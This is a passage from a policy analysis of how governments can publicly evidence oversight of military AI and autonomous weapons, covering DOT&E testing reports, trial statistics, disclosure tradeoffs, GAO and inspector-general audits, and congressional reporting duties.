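|---|---|---|---|
| Air Launched Effects | A swarm can reassign tasks when it loses a member, without an operator | Testers would need to examine the group as well as each drone | The Army wants swarms that keep working after losses |
| | The Army cancelled a 2024 demonstration because the technology was immature | The entry has no operational test results | The drones were not ready in 2024 |
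| | DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme in July 2025, after the Army moved it to an urgent procurement route | Independent testers will no longer report on it | The Army is in a hurry |
| LRASM | The Navy fielded it in November 2023, before operational testing | Units received the missile before the main check | It has been in service since then |
| | Firings had so far taken place in "benign" conditions | The live results say little about a real battle | Its performance under attack is less well proven, though not necessarily poor |
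| | Aircraft fired seven at a moving target in March 2025 | A more demanding test took place | The Navy fires them in salvos, but the result is secret |
| MQ-25 | DOT&E rejected prototype data as a basis for the production decision | Testers contradicted the Navy | The production design has a different fuel system and communications |
| | DOT&E had not approved any operational test plan | The main trials were still to come | The tanker was not close to combat use |

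The MQ-25 entry is the most convincing evidence that the checks find faults. After production delays, the Navy proposed to rely on flights made between 2019 and 2021 by a prototype that Boeing owned and operated. DOT&E objected that the prototype differed from the planned aircraft, used a different ground station, and had flown without DOT&E observers. This objection reveals very little that an enemy could use, because it concerns the quality of the Navy's evidence. Publishing a rejection of bad evidence usually reveals less than publishing a fault in the weapon.

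The Air Launched Effects entry would weaken any claim that no system is exempt from independent oversight. An autonomous swarm, some of whose members may carry lethal payloads, left that oversight before DOT&E had reported any operational trials. The Army may still test the swarm thoroughly, and Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any weapon it covers, but a foreign government can no longer expect to read an independent judgement of the results. The description of the swarm mostly lists what the Army hopes it will do, so an enemy should be careful about treating it as a list of capabilities.

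The LRASM entry is probably the most useful of the three to a rival navy. It discloses that the Navy attempted a live-warhead firing in July 2024 but failed to collect the required data, and that validating its simulations of the missile's lethality will be difficult without another such test. A rival could infer that the Navy is less certain about the damage the missile would do, but not that the warhead is weak.

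### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose engineers have retrained the imaginary loitering munition so that it no longer mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow. The army runs 300 trials and sees no unintended engagement, which here means an attack on anything other than a valid target. If the munition has a failure rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

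(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an army sees no failures in about 300 trials, it can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, the army would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 of them. Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be worrying, because an army that launched 2,000 munitions would expect 20 unintended engagements.

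The calculation also applies only to the conditions in the trials. If 280 trials took place on clear days and 20 in snow, the upper bound on the error rate in snow is about 14 per cent. A munition that attacked the wrong thing in one out of ten launches in snow would have a 12 per cent chance of completing the 20 snow trials without an error.

Independence is a particular problem for software. If the army flew the munition ten times over each of 30 similar scenes, the software might make the same choice every time. The evidence would then be closer to that from 30 trials than from 300, and the bound would be almost 10 per cent. The trials must also give the munition a chance to make a mistake. If only 60 of them had a tractor or other non-target in view, the bound for those encounters would be about 5 per cent.

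Expensive weapons rarely get close to 300 live trials. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three tests of a Navy anti-radar missile succeeded in the 2025 fiscal year. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Testers therefore rely partly on simulation, and a foreign reader would need to know whether they had checked the simulation against live firings.

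A breakdown by condition answers some of these doubts. The following one is invented.

| Conditions | Trials | Unintended engagements | 95 per cent upper bound | Armoured vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, radio link working | 100 | 0 | 3% | 94% |
| Snow, radio link working | 100 | 0 | 3% | 61% |
| Clear day, radio link jammed | 100 | 0 | 3% | 90% |

Each bound is three times as high as the bound for all 300 trials together, but the claim is stronger because the reader knows that the tests included snow and jamming. The jamming row matters most for the risk of an accidental attack, because in those trials the software had to avoid mistakes without a link to an operator who might correct them. The reader can also see that nobody tested the munition in snow and jamming together.

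An enemy that saw the last column would move its armour in snow. The state could remove that column, since a rival worried about accidents mainly needs the numbers on unintended engagements. But a munition that never fired in snow would also have no unintended engagements there. To rule this out, the state could add that the munition found more than half of the armoured vehicles in every condition. This would reveal a minimum but not the condition in which the munition performed worst.

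Details of errors can help an enemy too. If the summary disclosed that the system had attacked tractors in snow, an enemy might park old tractors near its tanks to draw fire.

### Ways to write the summary

A ministry can choose between several ways of protecting test results.

| Choice | What it might release about the munition | What it protects | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method without thresholds | The number of trials, the conditions, and how testers count an error | The results and the pass mark | Evidence that the munition did well |
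| Report pass or fail against a sealed standard | "Version 5 passed" | The results and the pass mark | Any idea of how demanding the standard was |
| Compare it with an older system | "Fewer errors than version 3" | The actual error rates | A measure of quality, unless the reader knows the older system |
| Round the numbers | "No more than 3 per cent in any condition" | Small differences that show where it is weakest | Small improvements or deteriorations |
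| Delay release | The full table after three years | Weaknesses that engineers have since fixed | Evidence about the current version |

The test method is the least sensitive thing to publish. American, Chinese and other experts recommended in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) that states publicly release aspects of how they test military AI. However, an enemy may notice what is missing from a published list of test conditions. The state can reduce this risk by using broad categories, such as "poor visibility" instead of "snow" and "netting", but readers then can't tell whether the testers covered both.

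A sealed standard has to exist before the trials begin. The ministry could prove that it did by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. If the ministry later released the document, outsiders could check that it matches the code. This would prevent officials from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but not from setting it too low in the first place.

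DOT&E reported that a new airborne jammer was at least as effective as the older one "against the threats tested", but not yet suitable for operations because of its reliability and availability. An enemy who had studied the older jammer could infer a minimum level of performance for the new one from that comparison. The loitering munition has no such history, so comparing it with its previous version would reveal less to an enemy, but the comparison would also be less meaningful.

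Rounded numbers can leak information when the ministry publishes them repeatedly. If the munition found "more than half" of the vehicles last year and "more than three quarters" this year, an enemy learns that an update has substantially improved it. Delaying publication prevents some of this leakage, but engineers often retrain existing software instead of replacing it, so an old weakness may survive several versions.

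For the munition, a sensible compromise would be to immediately publish the method, the rounded number of unintended engagements in each broad condition, and the minimum share of vehicles found. The exact table could follow once the army had retired that version and checked that its successors did not share its weaknesses. This would support the claim about accidental attacks without showing an enemy how to hide its armour.

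### Selective release and tests tuned to pass

These methods all assume that the published trials are representative. Suppose the munition's true rate of unintended engagements is 1 per cent. A single series of 300 trials would have about a 5 per cent chance of being clean, with no unintended engagements. If the army secretly ran 20 such series and published the best, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of publishing a clean one. A flawless munition would always produce a clean series, so it would be 20 times as likely as the faulty one to yield a clean published result if the army ran one series, but only 1.6 times as likely if the army chose the best of 20.

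The army could mislead its readers with only 306 trials if it saw six unintended engagements and discarded all six as "invalid" because of supposed problems with the test range. A rule against discarding any trials would not work, because some really are invalid.

Testers can also make the trials too easy. Engineers might train the munition on pictures of the test range until it recognises every tractor there, without making it better at recognising tractors elsewhere. More generally, CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. Another section of the U.S. Code bars contractors that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for its operational evaluation, but the ban doesn't remove pressure inside the military. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible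 Statecraft that the military personnel who conduct the tests "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want weapons in the field quickly.

One remedy is for the ministry to register its test plan before the trials, recording how many it intends to run, under which conditions, and what would make a trial invalid. It could publish the plan or, if the details were too sensitive, only its digital fingerprint. Afterwards, it would account for every trial, including those it cancelled or discarded. For example, it might report that it had planned 310 trials, cancelled four because of storms and discarded six as invalid under the registered plan, leaving 300.

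DOT&E already does part of this inside the Pentagon, where it approved 87 test plans and rejected one in the 2025 fiscal year. Its entry on the Army air-defence launcher gives an honest account of a disrupted test. The Army changed every missile flight test from the approved plan, cancelled one, and completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reloading vehicles kept breaking down. A simulation failed to model most of the missile flights, so DOT&E excluded that whole phase and explained why. But a foreign reader can't compare the results with the original plan, because the plan isn't public.

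Registration would not stop an army from rehearsing in secret and then registering only a test that it knew the munition would pass. Rehearsal may lead engineers to fix real faults, but they may fix only the faults the test will expose. An independent office could reduce this risk by waiting until the engineers had finished the software, then drawing the locations, weather and decoys at random from a long registered list. The army could then be confident of passing only if the munition could cope with most of the list.

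A state that reports every test also needs to publish a list of the systems that should be tested. Shortly before the July removal, DOT&E's *Publications* page still offered a public oversight list dated May 2026. POGO later found only a link to a version that requires a military access card. Without the public list, a foreign government that finds no entry for a weapon in the published summaries cannot tell whether the weapon is awaiting trials or, like the Army's swarm, has left the office's oversight.

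## Audit offices and inspectors general

Other watchdogs check whether bodies like DOT&E, which evaluates how well weapons work, do their jobs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress. An inspector general does it from inside a department, with a staff of auditors and investigators, and reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Pentagon has an Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), and some of its agencies have their own inspectors general. These watchdogs can read classified files about military AI and still publish some of what they find.

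### From secret files to a public report

One of their inquiries concerned Maven, software that American forces used to help identify targets in Iran. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has run part of Maven since December 2022. In September 2024, DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) disclosed that the Pentagon's and the NGA's inspectors general would jointly assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven.

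DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the memo that opened a later inquiry, cites a law that gives the inspector general's office access to any people and materials it considers necessary. The law also lets the defence secretary block an inquiry on national security grounds, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. The memo asks for two contacts within five days, one who knows the subject and one senior enough to deal with the office's leaders.

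Auditors send a draft to the body they have examined, which can correct mistakes and object to the findings. That body's officials also decide what is too sensitive to publish. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of the Pentagon's AI strategy and inventory, is the public version of a restricted report issued a month earlier. GAO states that it left out information the Pentagon "deemed sensitive". An audited department could therefore try to hide embarrassing information by calling it sensitive, and a foreign government could not notice this because it lacks the access to the restricted version that would reveal it.

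The final report on Maven, from February 2026, is classified, and DoD OIG offers no redacted version. The public tracking page, DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, lists one open recommendation but withholds its text. However, NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises the findings and the recommendation. The NGA had made "significant progress" with Maven and had fielded it in line with Pentagon policy, but it had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The inspectors general recommended that it create one. The classified wording may be more specific, but the summary reveals almost nothing useful to an enemy, so other classified audits could probably have a public summary too.

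After publication, the watchdogs track what happens to their recommendations. The DoD OIG calls a recommendation "resolved" when officials have agreed to act or proposed a suitable remedy, and "closed" only when it has verified the remedy. The inquiry it opened in June 2026 will check open recommendations from five earlier reports, two of them classified. GAO keeps a similar record, but recommendations can leave its priority list without being implemented. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Pentagon's list shrank from 79 to 53 in about a year. The Pentagon implemented 17 recommendations, while GAO stopped treating 16 as priorities and added seven.

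Some inspectors general also report on obstacles to their own work. NGA OIG's reports have standing headings for attempts to interfere with its independence, information that officials refused to provide, and closed inquiries whose results it did not disclose. A state could attach such entries to a certificate while revealing very little secret information.

### What the audits of defence AI found

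The 2022 audit is the broadest. GAO reviewed laws and strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations, and GAO has closed six. In one of those six, GAO asked for a roadmap towards a complete inventory of AI activities, because the existing inventory left out classified ones. GAO closed that recommendation when the Pentagon produced a roadmap, which does not show that the inventory is complete.

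The open recommendation concerns who is responsible for what. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s … Acquisition Process* (2024) had found a similar problem. A directive setting out the AI office's role was due in June 2022 but was still in draft two years later, and officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion. The evaluation did not assess how the office acquires AI. The inspectors dropped that part when they found the basic policy unfinished, and said they would consider returning to it. A foreign government that relied on the title would overestimate what the inspectors had checked.

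GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by four departments and agencies, including a review of 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the Pentagon's four purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It warns that the sample of 13 cannot represent all purchases. Officials working on Maven said they had difficulty deciding which rights to data and intellectual property the government needed. Officials at Project Linchpin, which builds AI infrastructure for the Army, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI.

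Other audits cover narrower subjects. Inside Defense reported on GAO's 2023 audit of guidance for buying AI, and FEDweek reported on another audit that year about the AI workforce. MeriTalk describes an inspector general's audit of Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 Pentagon systems.

| Audit | Main finding | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and inventory, GAO, 2022 | Strategies did not fully describe resources and risks; inventory omitted classified activities | Six of seven recommendations closed; Pentagon expects to finish the last by April 2027 |
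| Acquisition guidance, GAO, 2023 | No department-wide guidance on acquiring AI | Not established |
| Workforce, GAO, 2023 | Nobody had responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Not established |
| AI office's policy, DoD OIG, 2024 | Implementation plan and policy overdue | One recommendation closed on publication; follow-up on open items began in June 2026 |
| Advana, DoD OIG | Several required controls missing from links with other systems | Not established |
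| Maven, DoD OIG and NGA OIG, 2026 | Progress, but no formal process for prioritising capabilities | One recommendation, included in the June 2026 follow-up |
| AI purchases, GAO, 2026 | Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from purchases | Pentagon agreed to change its policy |

All these audits examine management, and none of the published findings gives the rate at which Maven misidentifies targets. If auditors examined the imaginary loitering munition, they could confirm that the trial records existed, that the approving office had received them before it signed, and that there were enough testers. They would be unlikely to test the munition themselves, for example by flying it over a snowy field with tractors in it.

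A few inquiries deal more directly with the use of force. GAO's October 2026 finding that Pentagon projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines also covered weapons. DoD OIG (2026), published in May, evaluated how well the Pentagon had carried out its plan for reducing civilian harm. But these inquiries, too, checked whether officials followed a plan or guideline.

Audits are also slow. The Maven inquiry took 17 months from announcement to report, and an army can retrain a munition's software many times in that time. An audit is therefore better evidence about an institution's habits than about the version of a weapon now in the field.

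Britain's equivalent of GAO, the National Audit Office (NAO), plans to do more work on AI, and in *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) it promises to help ensure that public bodies use AI "safely, ethically and transparently". Its audit of the Ministry of Defence's 2024–25 accounts, which did not concern AI, shows that an auditor can publicly criticise a very secret weapons programme without revealing anything about the weapons. UK Defence Journal reports that the NAO qualified its opinion (declined to endorse the accounts in full), partly because the ministry could not produce accounting evidence for many projects at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads.

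The NAO's access in the same audit was incomplete. According to Airforce Technology, the ministry did not brief the NAO on a serious breach of Afghans' data until a court lifted the order keeping the breach secret. An auditor with broad rights to see files may still not know which files to ask for.

### The audit of the testing office

GAO's review of DOT&E, published on 30 June 2026, is the most important of these audits for a foreign government, because DOT&E is one of the few bodies that publicly judge how weapons perform. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, expecting to save $300 million a year. Members of the two armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that the planned budget cut was almost 80 per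 cent (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

The figure of 126 appears in the slides that make up most of GAO's report. The appendix lists posts by area, and its entries for May 2025 add up to only 89, possibly because it omits areas that the reorganisation abolished. Its later entries add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some posts. Fewer people left than the cut in posts suggests, because only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

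The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell too. GAO gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the list |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

Staff cuts were only one cause of the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, others had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny, though it is unclear by how much. The remaining staff's workload still rose, from about two programmes per authorised post before the cuts to almost four in January 2026, assuming the list had not changed again by then.

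Coverage is thinnest for weapons on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee them, and staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid realistic trials. If the munition were on this route, a state could truthfully certify that it had an independent testing office even if that office had never examined the munition.

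The cuts also affected the quality of the work. GAO reports that the break in contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that staff had less secure space for handling classified information. Some staff had to assess weapons outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that covered emerging technologies, among other subjects, while new cyber and space units filled relatively quickly.

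DOT&E staff thought that more weapons might now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but they have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not identify any weapon fault that the office had missed because of the cuts, and it acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. However, GAO's staffing figures and its findings on the coverage of fast-track programmes do not depend on the staff's opinions.

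GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. Congress had already passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The August letter argues that the Pentagon is not complying. It also states that the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 audit of weapon-testing policy.

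### One audit, two conclusions

China could reasonably conclude from this audit that GAO is independent, since an agency under the Pentagon's control would probably not have published such damaging figures about the defence secretary's own decision. China should also conclude that American weapons testing is less thorough than it was. GAO's independence does not make up for the damage to DOT&E, which is a separate body.

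The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a watchdog is independent and, separately, a 50 per cent chance that the oversight it audits is sound. The following probabilities of an adverse report are invented:

| | Oversight is sound | Oversight is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog is independent | 30% | 80% |
| Watchdog is under the ministry's control | 5% | 5% |

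If the watchdog publishes an adverse report, the foreign government becomes more confident that the watchdog is independent (from 50 to 92 per cent) but less confident that the oversight is sound (from 50 to 29 per cent).

Disclosing an unfavourable audit benefits the state later because it makes the watchdog's favourable reports more convincing. Suppose the same watchdog audits a different weapons programme and reports no serious problem. Confidence in that programme's oversight would rise from 50 to 73 per cent. It would rise only to 59 per cent if the watchdog had never criticised anyone and the chance that it was independent was still 50 per cent. A state that attaches audits to a certificate should therefore include the unfavourable ones, even though they weaken its claims about the programmes concerned.

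However, criticism is strong evidence of a watchdog's independence only if it damages the ministry. Many of the AI audits found a missing plan or an overdue document, and officials readily agreed to fix the problem. A ministry could let a watchdog it controls publish findings like these to make the watchdog look independent. If controlled watchdogs published mild criticism 25 per cent of the time instead of 5, seeing such criticism would raise confidence that a watchdog is independent to only 69 per cent.

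An inspector general's report of December 2025 is a better test. It found that Hegseth had used a personal phone and an unapproved network to send information about air strikes two to four hours beforehand (DoD OIG, 2025). Months earlier, his chief spokesman had called the inquiry "a political witch hunt" and a "sham" (Flaherty and Martinez, 2025). The report is not about AI, but it is strong evidence that the people then running the office were willing to contradict the secretary.

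### Dismissals and staff cuts

That evidence applies to the people who produced the report, and governments can replace them. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither.

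Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, writing "That much is obvious", CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She postponed deciding on other remedies until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

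The Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president needed a good reason to dismiss the commissioners on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law on inspectors general is less restrictive, requiring only notice and an explanation, so the ruling may not settle the inspectors general's case, which was still open in July 2026.

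The pressure continued after the dismissals. In autumn 2025, Hegseth signed a memo to overhaul the military's watchdogs while the inspector general was still investigating him. Ali and Stewart of Reuters reported that he wanted to halt spurious investigations, while current and former officials feared that wrongdoing would go unreported. Lawmakers from both parties shared that concern (Newhouse, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, 2025). The Senate confirmed Storch's successor, Platte Moring (DoD OIG, *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*, 2025), who took office on 22 December, after the report on Hegseth had come out.

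Inspectors general across the government have also lost staff. By July 2026, the average office in a Cabinet department had 19 per cent fewer staff than at the end of 2024, and these offices were publishing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The administration had also withheld money from the council that coordinates them (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. The Pentagon's office has nevertheless continued to publish, and it opened its follow-up on AI recommendations six months after Moring arrived.

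The threat of dismissal makes a critical report more convincing, because its author risks more by publishing it, but makes a clean report less convincing, because the watchdog may have kept quiet out of fear. On the earlier figures, a clean report from a watchdog known to be independent would raise confidence in the oversight from 50 to 78 per cent. If fear made the watchdog half as likely to publish criticism, the same report would raise confidence only to 59 per cent. Staff cuts also make clean reports less convincing, because an office with fewer auditors will miss more faults.

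GAO belongs to Congress, so the dismissals of inspectors general did not include its staff. Its audits are therefore safer evidence for an American certificate than an inspector general's clean report. A state that relied on an inspector general would do well to disclose the office's staffing, any refusals of access, and the reasons for any dismissal, none of which would reveal a military capability.

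### What audits and inventories give away

Most of the AI audits give away very little, because an enemy gains little from learning that a policy is overdue. The review of DOT&E is slightly more revealing because it mentions a shortage of expertise in overseeing electronic warfare. An enemy might guess from this that faults in American jammers are more likely to escape notice, but would not know which jammers had faults, or whether any did.

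Audits of individual weapons can be much more useful to an enemy. In a July 2025 report on Britain's F-35 fighters, the NAO criticised delays and staff shortages (BBC, *Delays and shortages in UK's F-35 jet fleet, watchdog says*). According to the trade magazine European Security and Defence, the NAO also disclosed that the aircraft had no stand-off weapon for attacking ground targets from a distance, and would probably not get one until the early 2030s. A rival can learn from this that the aircraft have a weakness and roughly how long it will last.

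An inventory of military AI would be more sensitive still, because an enemy could learn from it which systems exist and, from each new edition, which ones the military had added. GAO's figure of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities reveals only the rough scale. But a count can reveal more if the state divides it into small categories. For example, a rise from zero to one under "autonomous munitions" would show that the state had a new weapon.

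Auditors can test an inventory without publishing it. They could pick munitions from depots and check that each one, with its software version, is on the secret list. Accountants call this a floor-to-book test, and it finds items that the records omit. If auditors picked 60 munitions at random and found all of them on the list, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the munitions in those depots were missing from it. They could publish that result without naming any system. But the test would not find munitions in depots they did not know about.

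Poor records can also make an honest state look deceptive. Auditors of the NGA's 2025 financial statements could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion, according to NGA OIG. They found serious weaknesses in the agency's property records and recommended floor-to-book tests and better checks on its internal software. If the agency had certified its inventory as complete that year, a foreign government that later found an unlisted system could not have known whether the agency had hidden it or lost track of it.

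## Reports that the law obliges militaries to give legislatures

Auditors choose what to examine, so a weapon can go for years without an audit. A reporting law instead requires the ministry to inform the legislature whenever a specified event happens, or on a fixed date each year. The last three National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set American defence policy, have each added a reporting requirement for autonomous weapons.

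### Three duties on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service lists the duties, all of which are owed to the defence committees of Congress.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | 30 days after the change | Notification or briefing |
| 2025, section 1066 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Every year until the end of 2029 | "Comprehensive report" |
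| 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive | 30 days after the waiver | Written and unclassified, with an optional classified annex |

The Congressional Research Service describes the 2024 duty as a notification, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it a briefing, which might leave little written record. Either way, the committees may know more than the public about the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon met his deadline and changed the directive on 3 September, it had to tell the committees by 3 October, even if it published nothing.

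The yearly report is the closest thing in American law to an inventory of autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it must include any system exempted from the senior review by a waiver. The 2026 act extended the report to cover legal reviews. It still does not cover all military AI, because headquarters software that only recommends targets would probably not count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

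These reports have one clear advantage over a statement to the United Nations. An American official who knowingly lies in a report that the law requires for Congress commits a crime, but nobody prosecutes a diplomat for a misleading submission to the UN.

### What a waiver notice must contain

Section 1061 added the newest duty to permanent US law as section 130g of title 10. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The defence secretary must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing "any waiver" under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex if he thinks one is necessary.

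Suppose the Pentagon waived the senior review of the imaginary loitering munition on 1 March because an enemy had started jamming its other drones. It would have to tell the committees by 31 March, when a battalion might already have been using the munition for four weeks. The committees could ask questions, hold a hearing or cut the programme's funding in the next budget, but section 130g gives them no power to stop the waiver. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that the section does not limit the scope of waivers and calls it "a measure of transparency".

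Section 130g would not require a second notice if the Pentagon said that the munition's waiver would last six months and then extended it for three years. Basumallik and colleagues suggest amending the law to require one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. They also warn that the yearly reports might omit waivers from previous years.

The phrase "successor directive" means that the reporting duty survives the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. But the rewrite could still make the duty almost irrelevant by exempting more weapons from senior review, because the Pentagon would then need fewer waivers and send fewer notices. A foreign government that somehow learned of the drop would have to read the new directive before it could treat the drop as a sign of stricter oversight.

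Section 130g sets no penalty for a late or missing notice. Congress wrote stronger duties elsewhere in the same act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1509 limits money for a command-and-control project until the secretary delivers a framework for measuring its progress. Section 1507 bars him from eliminating certain teams that test weapons against cyberattack unless he first sends Congress a certification. A ministry has much more reason to send a report when its money or freedom to act depends on it.

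A certificate that cites section 130g should give the section's title as well as its number, because the U.S. Code has two sections with that number. According to a footnote in *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, the other section 130g comes just before it.

### The wider AI duties in the 2026 act

Two other parts of the 2026 act cover military AI more generally. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to have an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare it for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The deputy secretary, who also decides on waivers for weapons, chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 31 January 2027, the committee must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, a forecast of where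 the technology is going, and a strategy with guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". It must also assess what adversaries are doing.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June showing whether it had, and they note that the act does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and need only meet every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. In March, Jim Banks, a Republican senator, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days. Interest from a senator in the president's party may do more than the act itself to keep the committee active.

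Section 1533 created the model assessment team mentioned earlier, which has until 1 June 2027 to finish its framework. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Officials must brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones, starting with the creation of the team, so legislators have several chances to notice a delay before the final deadline. But Congress set no minimum standard of performance, so officials could brief the committees on time about a framework that almost every system would pass.

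The definition of a major system is more worrying. It includes only systems with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon and excludes those still in research or testing. Software used by thousands of analysts would qualify, but the munition might not if only a few hundred soldiers operated it. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems that the Pentagon gives to only a few people, where the stakes may be highest. A state that certified it had assessed all its "major" AI systems would therefore need to explain which systems it had excluded from that term.

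The steering committee's report would be easier to release in part than most documents about weapons. The Pentagon could publish the governance policy and keep secret the assessment of adversaries, which would show China what American intelligence knows about it.

### The competing texts for 2027

The House and Senate armed services committees each finished a draft of the 2027 defence act in June 2026. Both drafts would change the rules on autonomous weapons, but by different means.

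| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year | The existing review process becomes law |
| Human role | Procedures must identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control |
| Incidents | A programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
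| Testing | Less detail, more deference to the Pentagon | Criteria in law, with the Pentagon's testing office responsible for meeting them |

Liang reports that the Senate text would also require records of the data and logic a system used to select its targets, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. MeriTalk reports that the House's incident programme would cover AI throughout the Pentagon, from development to operation.

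The Senate's plan to put the review into law would matter most to a foreign government, because changing a law takes a public vote. The defence secretary can now rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking anyone, and Congress learns of it up to a month later. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the power to waive the review, so it is unclear whether the review could still be waived.

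Either incident scheme could produce good evidence that the checks find faults. If the munition turned towards a tractor and its operator stopped it, the Senate's repository would record a near miss that might otherwise stay within the battalion. The Pentagon could publish the yearly total and the number of software changes that followed. But a rise in the total might mean that the weapons were getting worse, that the army was using more of them, or that soldiers were reporting more honestly. To tell these apart, the receiving state would need to know at least roughly how many launches there were, and that number is sensitive in wartime.

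The Senate committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill shows how writing a review into law can also loosen it. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would replace the three officials who now approve a weapon at each stage, and would have to consult the vice chairman only before fielding. Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If officials decided that version 5 of the munition's software was substantially similar to version 4, version 5 would need no new verification, even if the retraining had brought back the problem with tractors.

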